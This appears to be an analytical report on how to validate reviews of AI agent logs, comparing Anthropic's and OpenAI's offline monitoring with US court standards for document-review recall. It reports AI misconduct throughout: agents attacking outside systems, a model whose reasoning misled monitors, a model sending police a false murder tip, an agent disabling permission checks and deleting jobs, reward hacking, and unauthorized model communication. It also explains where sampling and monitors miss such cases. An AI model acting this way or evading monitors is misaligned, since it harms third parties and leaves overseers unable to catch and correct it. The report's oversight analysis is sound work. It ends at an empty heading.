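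The filter left out about 472 million transcripts, or 98% of the collection. Anthropic's description of the search does not mention a random sample of these. The filter may well have missed very little, because it's hard to attack an outside system without its address appearing in the log. Persuasive reasoning by the agent also can't stop a simple rule like this from flagging a transcript. But the rule works only for misconduct that involves the internet. An agent that deleted files on an internal server might leave no outside address in its log.

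People could hardly have read enough transcripts to test the filter. If they had read 3,000 of the 472 million at random and found nothing, the rest could still have contained up to about 470,000 cases. If Claude had reviewed another 9.2 million transcripts, drawn at random from those the filter left out, and found nothing, the filter could have missed at most about 150 cases of a kind that Claude recognizes. The extra review would have doubled the cost of Claude's part of the search. A smaller sample could still have revealed a common flaw in the filter, such as a failure to recognize addresses in a particular log format.

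Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small test. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four would only show with 95% confidence that recall was at least 47%. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, in environments where internet access had been left open by mistake. Incidents with other causes might be harder to find.

The search found the break-in by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's newer offline monitors would have missed it because the model's reasoning misled them. One likely reason for the difference is that the search started from a factual question about internet access, while the monitors had to judge whether the agent was doing real harm.

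### Milder cases reported in October

The September result covers only incidents of "similar or worse severity". On October 9, Anthropic reported another group of unintended actions, which it considered much less severe than the break-ins.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model had been assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about the homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the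 delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

Anthropic says it observed the October cases during evaluations and internal use, and that these are the ones it has identified to date, so there may be more. The false tip was almost two months old when the company published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. If the run was in that collection, its log should have contained a web address and passed the filter. Claude may then have judged it too mild to count. That would be consistent with what Anthropic reported in September, but its finding of "no other cases" did not mean there had been no other misconduct.

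The case also shows how a monitor can miss misconduct if it checks only for broken rules. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude's instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but they did not rule out sending in an ordinary form. A monitor that compared the log with this list could have left the run unflagged, although most people would say a false murder tip needs follow-up.

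Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these." Planted cases, such as false form submissions, could help Anthropic decide when its monitoring meets that standard.

### What the routine monitors cover

Anthropic also routinely monitors its internal traffic. Its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to mid-July, gives the share of each type of traffic that its offline monitors check. The table is based on the summary in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A scaffold is the software that lets a model work as an agent.

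| Traffic | What the monitor sees | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
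| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false positives and sends about 50 runs a week to researchers. At ten runs an hour, reviewing them takes five hours. If each log had 100,000 words, reading all 50 in full would take about 330 hours, which is full-time work for eight people.

According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic of which the company checked only 0.2%. If Anthropic sampled whole runs at that rate, it would have about a 1.2% chance of including any of the six runs from the July incidents. If it sampled individual model calls instead, longer runs would be more likely to be included, and an attack with 500 calls would have a 63% chance of having at least one call checked.

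The monitor would still have to flag a call it checked. If it flags half the calls in an attack, as Anthropic later found for one incident, there is a 39% chance that it checks and flags at least one of the 500. If it flags 1% of them, as in the Mythos 5 incident, the chance is about 1%. Sampling calls therefore works fairly well for long attacks that the monitor detects easily, but adds little protection against other attacks.

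The sampling rates also look poorly matched to the risk. Cybersecurity tests instruct a model to attack something, and they can produce misconduct far more often than other work. In one UK AISI test described by rud.is, which deliberately gave models internet access, 10 of 122 runs (8%) led to autonomous actions against real targets, about 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's July review. Weighted sampling would usually check such tests at a much higher rate than ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

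In one incident described by rud.is, Anthropic had no agent logs to review because it neither logged nor monitored an employee's AI use. The employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started others with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

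### Ninety-two reads from 133 million exchanges

Anthropic's Risk Report also describes a review of chats between contractors and its models, which posed the same problem as agent runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts.

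Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message people sent in that period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

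The table shows what this reading can rule out with 95% confidence, if the readers recognized every case they saw.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by people | Cases still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | 0 | 757 |
| Red-teaming | 378 | 30 | 34 |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 | 0 |

People read everything for the 62, so that result doesn't rely on a statistical estimate. Anthropic set aside most of the others because of where they came from. Nearly all of them were plausibly harmless, since red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, but a red-teaming job would also be good cover for someone who wanted the answers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Anthropic could easily have taken a larger sample from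 this group. Reading all 378 at ten an hour would have taken about 38 hours.

All 92 cases came from conversations that Sonnet 5 flagged, so they provide no evidence about the conversations it did not flag. A random sample of the unflagged conversations would not have added much either. Even if reviewers had read 3,000 of them and found them all harmless, there could still have been up to 133,000 cases among the rest.

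Anthropic may already have had better evidence in the red-teaming transcripts, because contractors who tried to get help with biological weapons had in effect produced planted cases. If the contractors' assignments show which conversations these were, Anthropic could calculate the share that Sonnet 5 flagged. This would measure recall for openly dangerous requests, though someone with a real plan would probably be more discreet.

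Reviewers could also check people instead of exchanges. Anthropic argues that the gap probably did not raise the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. According to rud.is, Anthropic reasons that serious help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. If so, reviewers would be looking for a person with a suspicious history, and there were only about 50,000 people. Checking 3,000 of them at random and finding nothing would limit the number of missed people to about 48. Each person had about 2,700 exchanges on average, so reviewers would need to summarize or search each history.

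Because of the gap, Anthropic now considers it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Its February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

### Warnings that people dismissed

Two other disclosures concern problems that had already been noticed. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. A common flaw is that a model can earn the reward by cheating. People decide what to do about each flagged environment, and Anthropic found that they had sometimes dismissed real flaws as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

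Workload seems more likely to have been a cause than the low-prevalence effect, because flaws were fairly common. When Anthropic stopped changes to its environments for about a month in April, it flagged over 10% of those in use for various problems. The company says that it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that flaws were outpacing its ability to filter or fix them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

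OpenAI had a similar problem before the Hugging Face incident. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that an internal team had seen the models communicating without authorization as early as late May, but nobody escalated it as significant. Better ranking of transcripts would not have helped in either case, because a person had already seen the warning.

### GovAI's criticism

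GovAI concludes that what OpenAI and Anthropic have published isn't enough for outsiders to assess how well offline monitoring works. As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything on the subject. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, a kind of planted case. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts, but not how often they get through the later filters to a person.

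It recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.
3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they stand for.

Multiplying the first three figures gives an estimate of the share of misconduct a company would catch. If it monitors 25% of some type of traffic, 80% of the attacks in the monitored traffic reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 80% of those, it catches 16%. If it published only the 80% flag rate, it would appear to catch five times as much misconduct as it does. The fifth recommendation matters because the estimate assumes that real misconduct is as easy to detect as the synthetic attacks.

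The list would be stronger with random checks of what the monitor did not flag, because synthetic attacks cover only misconduct that somebody has imagined. Companies should also say which systems keep no logs, because the share of outputs monitored can look high if the total excludes those systems.

Anthropic has published some of this information. The coverage rates in its August report are the kind of figure described in the first recommendation. Its April test, in which four of five planted transcripts got through the second stage, is relevant to the second recommendation, although the sample is very small. Anthropic also corrected its April report three days after publishing it. According to the changelog in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), red-teamers had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. This distinction is similar to the one behind GovAI's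 complaint about flag rates.

OpenAI staff have responded to a similar criticism, that employee reports are a low bar for testing a monitor. They replied that current models reveal a lot in their written reasoning, so monitors should be able to detect a model that is planning to evade them. They also call further adversarial testing of the monitor a high priority. Their argument about written reasoning is a reason to expect good recall, but it is not a measurement of recall, and the Mythos 5 incident shows that a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor.

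A reasonable argument against publishing everything is that a future model might learn from the details which of its actions nobody checks. According to rud.is, Anthropic left specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of its August report to keep them out of search engines and training data. The argument is weaker for recall figures, because learning that, say, 80% of planted deletions reach a reviewer would not show a model how to get its own deletions into the other 20%.

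## What courts accept as a defensible review

OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves how many logs to read and what to publish about it. A lawyer who searches a client's files for a US lawsuit has less freedom, because the other side can challenge the search and a judge can order a new one. The review has to be defensible, meaning the lawyer can show a judge that its method, extent and checks were reasonable. In the decisions that shaped this practice, judges wanted evidence that a search had worked but did not set a minimum recall.

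### The duty behind the signature

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every response to a discovery request. By signing, the lawyer certifies "after a reasonable inquiry" that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose such as delay, and is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome given what is at stake.

The lawyer does not certify that the response is complete. Rule 26(g) applies the words "complete and correct" only to disclosures, such as the evidence each side must name early on to support its own case. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* had confused disclosures with responses, and Judge Peck (2012) explained the difference. He wrote that no lawyer using any method could honestly certify that a search of more than three million emails had produced a complete result.

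Rule 26(b)(1) lets each side request only material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. To decide what is proportional, judges weigh the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden of finding it outweighs the likely benefit.

Neither rule mentions recall. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that Rule 26 defines the scope of discovery but not what counts as a successful search, and that federal courts have rarely addressed this in general terms. But a reasonable inquiry includes checking the result. Francis (2021), in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, writes that a court might accept a person's search of their own paper file without a later check, but not a software-assisted search of hundreds of thousands of documents.

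### Three early rulings on software

In *Da Silva Moore*, five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination. Both sides accepted that MSL could use software to rank its emails, but they disagreed about the details. MSL wanted to review and hand over only the top 40,000, at an estimated $5 each. Judge Peck called this a "pig in a poke" and said the cutoff had to depend on the results as well as the cost, since stopping at 40,000 might leave out many highly relevant emails.

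The judge accepted a plan with more checks. After senior lawyers had trained the software, MSL would test it in seven rounds of at least 500 documents each, and add rounds if the results were still changing. It would then read 2,399 random documents that the software had rejected. The plaintiffs would see everything MSL had read during this process, except privileged documents, which are mainly confidential communications with lawyers.

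The plaintiffs objected that nobody had said how many relevant documents the last sample could contain before the review failed. Peck preferred to decide after seeing the documents. One "smoking gun" might mean retraining the software, while several documents that added nothing to the case might not matter. His approach makes sense for judging what a sample contains, but a small sample could easily miss a rare smoking gun. Even if all 2,399 sampled documents were irrelevant, about 3,700 relevant ones could remain among the three million.

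Three years later, the mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale agreed on a protocol for technology-assisted review (TAR) before they began. Peck (2015) approved the protocol in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al.* and wrote that courts would now routinely let a party use TAR on its own documents. He added that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because parties might otherwise avoid it for fear of spending more arguing about it than they would save by using it.

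Under the protocol, each company would sample the documents its software had rated as probably irrelevant. It would then tell the other side how many such documents there were, how many it had sampled, how many of those were relevant, and what recall this implied. The protocol set no minimum recall.

Rio Tinto's software vendor did have a pass mark. It would end the review when the share of relevant documents in a sample of those the software rejected was within the margin of error. If that meant the protocol's margin of 2 percentage points, a poor review could pass. Suppose 30,000 of a million documents are relevant, and the software rejects 950,000. If 2% of the rejected documents are relevant, the review has missed 19,000 relevant documents and its recall is only 37%.

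In a second opinion in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, issued in July, Peck (2015) appointed Maura Grossman as special master, an expert who handles part of a case for the court. According to ComplexDiscovery, Grossman issued revised validation and audit protocols several months later.

The third dispute was about whether a court could force a party to use TAR. Pauline Hyles, who alleged that New York City had demoted her because of discrimination, wanted the city to search its documents with TAR, but the city preferred keywords. Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York et al*, thought TAR was the better tool in most cases but refused to impose it, because the party that holds the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. The results must be "reasonable and proportional", but the tool need not be the best available. If Hyles later showed that the results were deficient,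 the city might have to search again.

The other side then has the difficult task of showing what is missing from files it can't see. A validation protocol gives it some evidence.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The most detailed protocol among these cases comes from an antitrust lawsuit against chicken producers. Weiner and Backhouse (2019), two e-discovery lawyers, write that it attracted significant attention in their field. The order, by Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, carries Grossman's signature as special master. For a review that uses TAR, the procedure is:

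1. Divide the collection into documents that the review marked relevant, documents that a person read and rejected, and documents that the software excluded from human review.
2. Draw 500 random documents from those marked relevant, 500 from those a person rejected, and 2,000 from those the software excluded.
3. Mix all 3,000 together, with no sign of where each came from or how anyone had judged it.
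4. Have a lawyer who knows the case judge every document.
5. Use these verdicts to estimate how many relevant documents are in each group, and calculate recall.
6. Give the other side and the special master the recall estimate, a table of all 3,000 verdicts, and copies of the relevant documents that the review had missed, except privileged ones.
7. Discuss with the other side whether the review is substantially complete. If the missed documents include a substantial number that are important and new, continue the review and repeat the test. If the two sides can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can ask the court to review the decision.

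This closely resembles the three-group sample that Grossman and Cormack recommend, with somewhat larger numbers. The same order also covers manual reviews, where software excludes no documents, so the party samples 2,500 of the documents that people rejected instead of 500. Manual reviewers therefore have to prove their recall too, consistent with the principle that TAR should not face a higher standard than manual review.

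The recall estimate covers all three groups:

recall = found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected + never read)

The table works through an invented review of a million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 60,000 | 500 | 400 | 48,000 |
| Read and rejected | 90,000 | 500 | 50 | 9,000 |
| Excluded by software | 850,000 | 2,000 | 14 | 5,950 |

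The estimated recall is 48,000 ÷ 62,950, or 76%. The order requires only this figure, but with samples of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 81%. As with stopping rules, repeating the test after a failure gives a review extra chances to pass by luck.

The special master and the other side see how the expert judged all 3,000 documents, but the order does not require the party to hand over the irrelevant ones. In *Da Silva Moore*, MSL volunteered to show the plaintiffs its training documents, including the irrelevant ones. Peck later noted that courts were split on whether to require such disclosure, and that training documents matter much less with continuous active learning. The other side can look for gaps in what it receives, and ask for a recall estimate and a check of the rejected documents.

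### What a recall figure leaves out

The Diisocyanates case shows how much a recall figure depends on which documents it covers. The plaintiffs accused chemical companies of conspiring to raise the price of ingredients for polyurethane. Five of the companies had collected more than 10 million documents between them. Each side asked the court to approve its own search terms and TAR method, and Francis, the special master, recommended that the court reject both proposals.

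The companies planned to narrow the collection with search terms, estimate from a random sample how many relevant documents were left, and review until they had found 70% of that number. They would then sample the unread documents to check that they had reached 70% recall.

The initial estimate would be rough. In Francis's example, 72 of 2,400 sampled documents are relevant, which implies 3,000 relevant documents in a collection of 100,000. The companies would stop after finding 2,100. But the sample is consistent with anywhere from about 2,400 to 3,800 relevant documents, so recall could be between 55% and 88%, which made the final check essential.

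That check ignored everything the search terms had removed. Grossman, this time the plaintiffs' expert, explained the problem with an example in which 100,000 documents are relevant. Search terms keep 70,000 of them, and TAR finds 49,000 of those. The companies would report 70% recall, although they had found only 49% of the relevant documents. Francis concluded that measuring the TAR stage alone would be "plainly unreasonable".

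The companies had not systematically tested their search terms either. Their terms matched 29% to 55% of the documents, depending on the company, while the plaintiffs' terms matched 67% to 87%. Nobody knew how many of the additional documents were relevant, so nobody could judge whether searching them was worth the cost.

Francis also criticized the companies for relying on recall alone. With continuous active learning, lawyers can check the last few batches they reviewed to see how many relevant documents are still turning up and how important those documents are. Stopping is reasonable if the latest relevant documents are routine invoices, but not if they are important evidence.

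The plaintiffs wanted reviewers to continue at least until two batches in a row contained no more than 5% to 10% relevant documents, none of them both new and more than marginally important. They also wanted a blind check of 5,000 documents, including 1,500 that the search terms had removed. Francis, the special master, thought a rigid stopping rule would be arbitrary, because a batch could contain many relevant invoices that added nothing. He also thought the plaintiffs went too far by including reviewers' mistakes in the recall calculation, which courts had generally not required.

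The table below calculates recall in three ways for the invented review from the Broiler Chicken example. The calculations assume that search terms had already removed another 600,000 documents, 12,000 of them relevant.

| What the figure covers | Who used or proposed it | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR stage only, trusting the reviewers | The companies in Diisocyanates | 60,000 ÷ 65,950 | 91% |
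| TAR stage and reviewers' mistakes | The Broiler Chicken order | 48,000 ÷ 62,950 | 76% |
| Search terms, TAR stage and reviewers' mistakes | The plaintiffs in Diisocyanates | 48,000 ÷ 74,950 | 64% |

All three figures describe the same review. Francis suggested that courts could allow for reviewers' mistakes by raising the acceptable recall, for example from 70% to 72% or 75%. But in this example the mistakes make a 15-point difference, and the comparisons in the ACEDS article showed even larger gaps.

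Francis also argued that it is too late to correct the reviewers once recall is calculated, so careful parties check the reviewers' work during the review. That is a good reason to check early, but it doesn't make a recall figure that leaves out reviewers' mistakes any more accurate.

### What makes a review defensible

No decision provides an official checklist. But the orders, together with the advice of Ahmadia and colleagues, suggest five things that a review team should be able to show:

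1. **A defined collection.** Rio Tinto and Vale had to list the people and systems their documents came from, and to read any document that the software couldn't evaluate. Under Gilbert's order, parties also had to report files they still couldn't open at the end of discovery, for example because of encryption. The order's recall test assumes that someone has already established that the collection is adequate.
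2. **A method chosen beforehand.** Parties in the chicken case that wanted to use TAR had to name the software and explain how they would train and check it. The other side then had seven days to raise concerns. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a written plan that covers the targets, the acceptable margin of error, who will judge the sample, and what result would lead to more review. One page can be enough for a simple case.
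3. **A stated reason for stopping.** This could be that few relevant documents are still turning up and the latest ones add nothing new. Peck thought courts were unlikely to approve a stopping point before the parties had trained the software and checked its results. The team can still say in advance what evidence it will use.
4. **A sample of the discarded documents.** It should include documents that people rejected as well as those nobody read, and whoever judges it should not know the earlier verdicts. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that the judges then look at the earlier verdicts and reconsider any disagreements. This can catch real errors, but it could also draw them toward the original answer, so they should log every change.
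5. **Records that another expert can check.** These include how the team drew the sample, who judged it, the criteria they used, and the raw counts. They should also include any failed test and what the team did about it.

Raw counts matter because nobody can recalculate recall from a percentage alone. In a 2024 dispute involving Uber, which Ahmadia and colleagues cite, both sides agreed that the company would disclose its recall and prevalence, but they went to court over whether it also had to disclose the underlying numbers.

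### Where 70% to 80% comes from

Lawyers often treat recall of 70% to 80% as good enough. An appendix to Gilbert's order describes a recall estimate of about that size as consistent with an adequate review. The order does not explain where the range comes from.

Lawyers had used similar targets long before. Peck describes a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents about a train accident, aiming to find at least 75% of the relevant ones. The range may also be based on the practical ceiling of about 70% that Grossman and Cormack describe for manual review. If so, it partly reflects disagreement between reviewers.

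The 70% to 80% recall range is a weak legal standard. Under Gilbert's order, a review with recall somewhat below the range may be adequate, and one within or above it may be inadequate, depending on how many documents the review missed and what they were. In Diisocyanates, the parties generally agreed that courts often consider 70% to 80% reasonable, so Francis did not have to rule on the range. In the Uber case, the court declined to specify a percentage, according to Ahmadia and colleagues.

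The range in the order also applies to estimates that use an expert's blind judgments and count reviewers' mistakes against the review. A party that reports 75% without counting those mistakes has met a lower standard.

Much of this practice also traces to one person, Grossman, who helped develop continuous active learning, signed the Broiler Chicken order, and was the plaintiffs' expert in Diisocyanates, where the plaintiffs proposed a check that closely resembled that order. The order and the proposal are therefore not independent support for the same approach, though this doesn't make the range wrong.

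### The dispute over fixed targets

Ahmadia and colleagues argue that reaching a fixed recall figure, such as 75% or 80%, does not by itself make a review complete. They give three reasons. First, proportionality means that a major patent case may justify more searching than a routine employment dispute. Second, recall does not measure wasted effort. A search with 95% recall and 10% precision returns nine irrelevant documents for every relevant one. Third, recall is hard to measure.

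A precise recall target is hard to enforce because measuring recall precisely requires judging many documents. To estimate recall to within 5 percentage points, a sample needs to contain about 385 relevant documents. That means judging about 3,850 documents if 10% of the collection is relevant, or about 38,500 if 1% is. With a smaller sample, a court often couldn't tell a review with 72% recall from one with 78%, so a strict cutoff of 75% would pass or fail many reviews by chance.

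The main argument for measuring recall is that lawyers can be badly wrong about how well they have searched. The searchers in Blair and Maron's study believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but their average recall was about 20%. If a team can declare its own search reasonable without measuring recall, an error of that size may go unnoticed.

Some lawyers want recall to have a larger role. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2013 article by Karl Schieneman and Thomas Gricks on using recall and other validation statistics to satisfy Rule 26(g), and a reply by Grossman and Cormack that questioned relying on recall. Either side in a lawsuit can want a number. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* complained that without one the court was "kicking the can down the road", while the companies in *Diisocyanates* wanted 70% as a safe stopping point.

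The objections are good reasons not to judge a review by recall alone, but they don't justify leaving recall unmeasured. Ahmadia and colleagues themselves recommend choosing metrics and completion criteria before the review begins. They also advise lawyers to be wary of promising a specific result, or to leave room to change it for good cause. If a review falls short and further work would cost too much, the two sides may agree to accept it anyway.

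That flexibility suits parties that have to produce documents, and three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. It could also let a team lower its target after seeing a bad result. A team can limit this by setting a target in advance, reporting the result whatever it is, and explaining any decision to stop below the target. A judge can evaluate that explanation much more easily than a claim that the search was reasonable.

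### Generative AI

Courts developed these standards for classifiers that learn from documents people have labeled. A language model can instead sort documents according to a written prompt. Ahmadia and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no judicial precedent specifically addressed this use of generative AI. They argue that lawyers can still defend this approach if they measure its performance as they would for any other method.

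Recent disputes about TAR suggest what parties may argue about. Ahmadia and colleagues report that both sides in the Insulin Pricing litigation, decided in April 2025, accepted the need to validate the TAR model but disagreed about which documents the validation should cover. The Diisocyanates parties had fought over the same question, which doesn't depend on the kind of software.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend three stages for review with a language model. Experts first write a prompt and refine it on a small, varied set of documents. They then test it on a fresh random sample of about 1,000 documents, and run it on the whole collection only if the results are good enough. Whoever writes the prompt should not see the test documents, since a prompt written to fit them would make the model look better than it is.

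Testing first can save money, because a team can fix a bad prompt before paying for a full run. But the suggested sample is fairly small. If 10% of the documents are relevant, a sample of 1,000 contains about 100 relevant ones, so an estimate of 80% recall could be off by about 8 points either way.

The test also applies only to the prompt, model and collection that the team used. Ahmadia and colleagues advise testing again if any of these changes, and usually once more at the end of the review. They warn against treating the model's explanations as proof that its verdicts are correct. An explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a persuasive one may lead reviewers to trust it too much.

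The parties may also disagree about whether the other side can see the prompt. Ahmadia and colleagues argue that a prompt can reveal a lawyer's analysis of the case, which US law often protects, so they suggest disclosing the sampling method and overall results instead. Judge Peck took a partly similar view of earlier software in 2012. He was less interested in the science inside the "black box" than in whether the software found relevant documents with reasonably high recall and precision, but he thought the other side might also need to see the documents used to train it.

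## How much review is enough for agent logs

The 70% to 80% recall range from the courts is little help in deciding how many agent logs to read, because the cases reviewers look for are too rare for a developer to measure recall that precisely. It makes more sense to weigh how much more reading it would take to find the next case against the value of finding it.

### The price of the next find

In the invented example, where 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are concerning, finding each one costs far more as reviewers move down the queue. The table assumes that reading costs $50 an hour, or $5 per transcript, and that reviewers recognize every concerning transcript they read.

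| Part of the queue | Cases | Hours per find | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 80 | 12.5 | $625 |
| Next 40,000 | 15 | 267 | $13,300 |
| Last 950,000 | 5 | 19,000 | $950,000 |

If reviewers recognize only 80% of cases, each price rises by a quarter.

The marginal rule is to keep reading as long as the expected value of reading the next transcript exceeds its cost:

p × V > c

Here p is the chance that the reviewer finds a case in the transcript, V is the value of finding one, and c is the cost of reading the transcript. If finding a case is worth $5,000 and reading a transcript costs $5, reviewers should continue while at least one transcript in 1,000 yields a case. They would stop after the top 10,000 transcripts, because the rate then drops from one in 125 to one in 2,667. If finding a case is worth $100,000, they should read the top 50,000.

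A recall target also implies a value for each find, even if nobody states it. In this example, a developer that insists on 95% recall instead of stopping at 80% acts as if each of the last 15 finds is worth at least $13,300, whether it is a deleted database or a link-shortener trick. Stopping at 80% implies a lower value.

The value of finding a problem is the harm that finding it prevents, which can differ greatly from the harm the agent did. If an agent deletes a colleague's files and the colleague notices at once, finding the log later prevents little further harm. Finding the first example of a fault that affects thousands of runs could be very valuable, but finding the twentieth adds almost nothing. Reviewers should rank transcripts by p × V, the probability of finding a problem times the value of finding it, instead of by suspicion alone. If reading a transcript has a 0.1% chance of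 preventing $1 million in harm, its expected value is $1,000, compared with $50 for a transcript with a 10% chance of preventing $500 in harm.

Nobody can value such harms precisely, but rough estimates may be enough. The prices in the table differ by factors of about 20 and 70, so an estimate off by a factor of three would often lead to the same decision.

The harder problem is estimating p for transcripts nobody has read. Recent verdicts give some indication, but finds can stop for a while and then start again. A random sample from further down the queue gives better evidence. The marginal rule would never justify reading that sample for its finds alone, but the sample's main value is that it helps the developer decide whether to continue.

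### Finding nearly every case

Finding nearly every case by reading down the queue takes many hours, and proving that nearly every case has been found takes even more. In the invented example, reviewers needed at least 16,100 hours to show 80% recall, even with the fastest of the guaranteed stopping rules.

A developer can often do better by using the queue to discover a kind of misconduct, then searching all the logs for other instances. Suppose reviewers find an agent misusing a link-shortening service. The service's address appears in 2,000 of the million logs, and 30 of those are concerning. Reading all 2,000 takes 200 hours, or less than 7 hours per concerning log, and turns up cases that the monitor ranked near the bottom.

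For this aim, reviewers have done enough when they have read every search match for each known kind of misconduct, and have read down the general queue until finding another case would take more time than it is worth. The developer can then claim high recall for misconduct that always leaves a searchable trace, but should not give a recall figure for anything else.

### The chance of at least one catch

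To learn whether anything severe happened, a developer needs to catch only one severe case. If there are k of them and the review catches each with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − r)^k

| Number of cases | r = 20% | r = 50% | r = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 75% | 96% |
| 4 | 59% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

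These catch rates are realistic for a monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites METR tests in which monitors caught 52% of cases on average without access to the agent's reasoning and 80% with it. The rate for a whole review will be lower, because reviewers also miss cases.

The same formula applies to a developer that wants one example of each kind of misconduct. A review that catches only 20% of cases of one kind will probably find an example if there are ten. If that kind occurs once a month, the review has a 74% chance of finding an example within six months. Modest but regular reading is therefore enough to discover recurring faults if the developer can tolerate the wait, but it would probably miss an event that happens only once.

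The formula gives much too high a probability if the misses share a cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all four severe cases come from runs that the monitor never reads, and that otherwise the review has a 71% chance of catching each case. The average catch rate is still 50%, but the chance of catching at least one of the four falls from 94% to 70%. It would stay at 70% even with a hundred cases.

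OpenAI monitored nearly all of its internal coding traffic, but according to Charnock and colleagues, it did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Those monitors therefore could not have caught any of that activity, however many runs it involved.

Improving the monitor doesn't help with runs it never reads, but a separate check, such as a search of network logs, might. If that search caught half of the severe cases, independently of the monitor, the chance of catching at least one of the four would rise from 70% to 98%. A developer who wants to catch at least one should therefore put some effort into checks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the monitor.

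### New logs, new models and delay

As new transcripts arrive, reviewers can combine random samples from different months. If 500 random transcripts from one month contain no concerning cases, up to 0.6% of that month's transcripts could still be concerning. After a year of monthly samples this size with no cases, the limit falls to 0.05%.

However, the yearly limit applies to the average over the year. If a developer introduced a new agent two months ago, only about 1,000 of those reads are from the period since then, so the limit for that period is 0.3%. Monitors also change. Charnock and colleagues warn that findings about a monitoring system can soon become outdated, and report that Anthropic sometimes updates its filters without testing the effect on recall. A developer should run new planted cases through the pipeline whenever it changes the agent, the monitor or a filter. It can also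 run the old and new monitors side by side for a month, and have people read the transcripts that only one of them ranks highly.

The sooner reviewers find a harmful behavior, the more harm they can prevent. If an agent repeats a harmful action once a day and would otherwise go unnoticed for 30 days, finding it on day 2 prevents 28 repetitions, while finding it on day 29 prevents one. Reviewers should therefore read each day's most suspicious transcripts that day instead of waiting for a complete monthly ranking, starting with those from agents that are still running or can affect outside systems. Reading every transcript above a fixed suspicion score, instead of a fixed number each day, lets reviewers read more on days when more transcripts look suspicious.

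### A protocol for 6,000 reads a month

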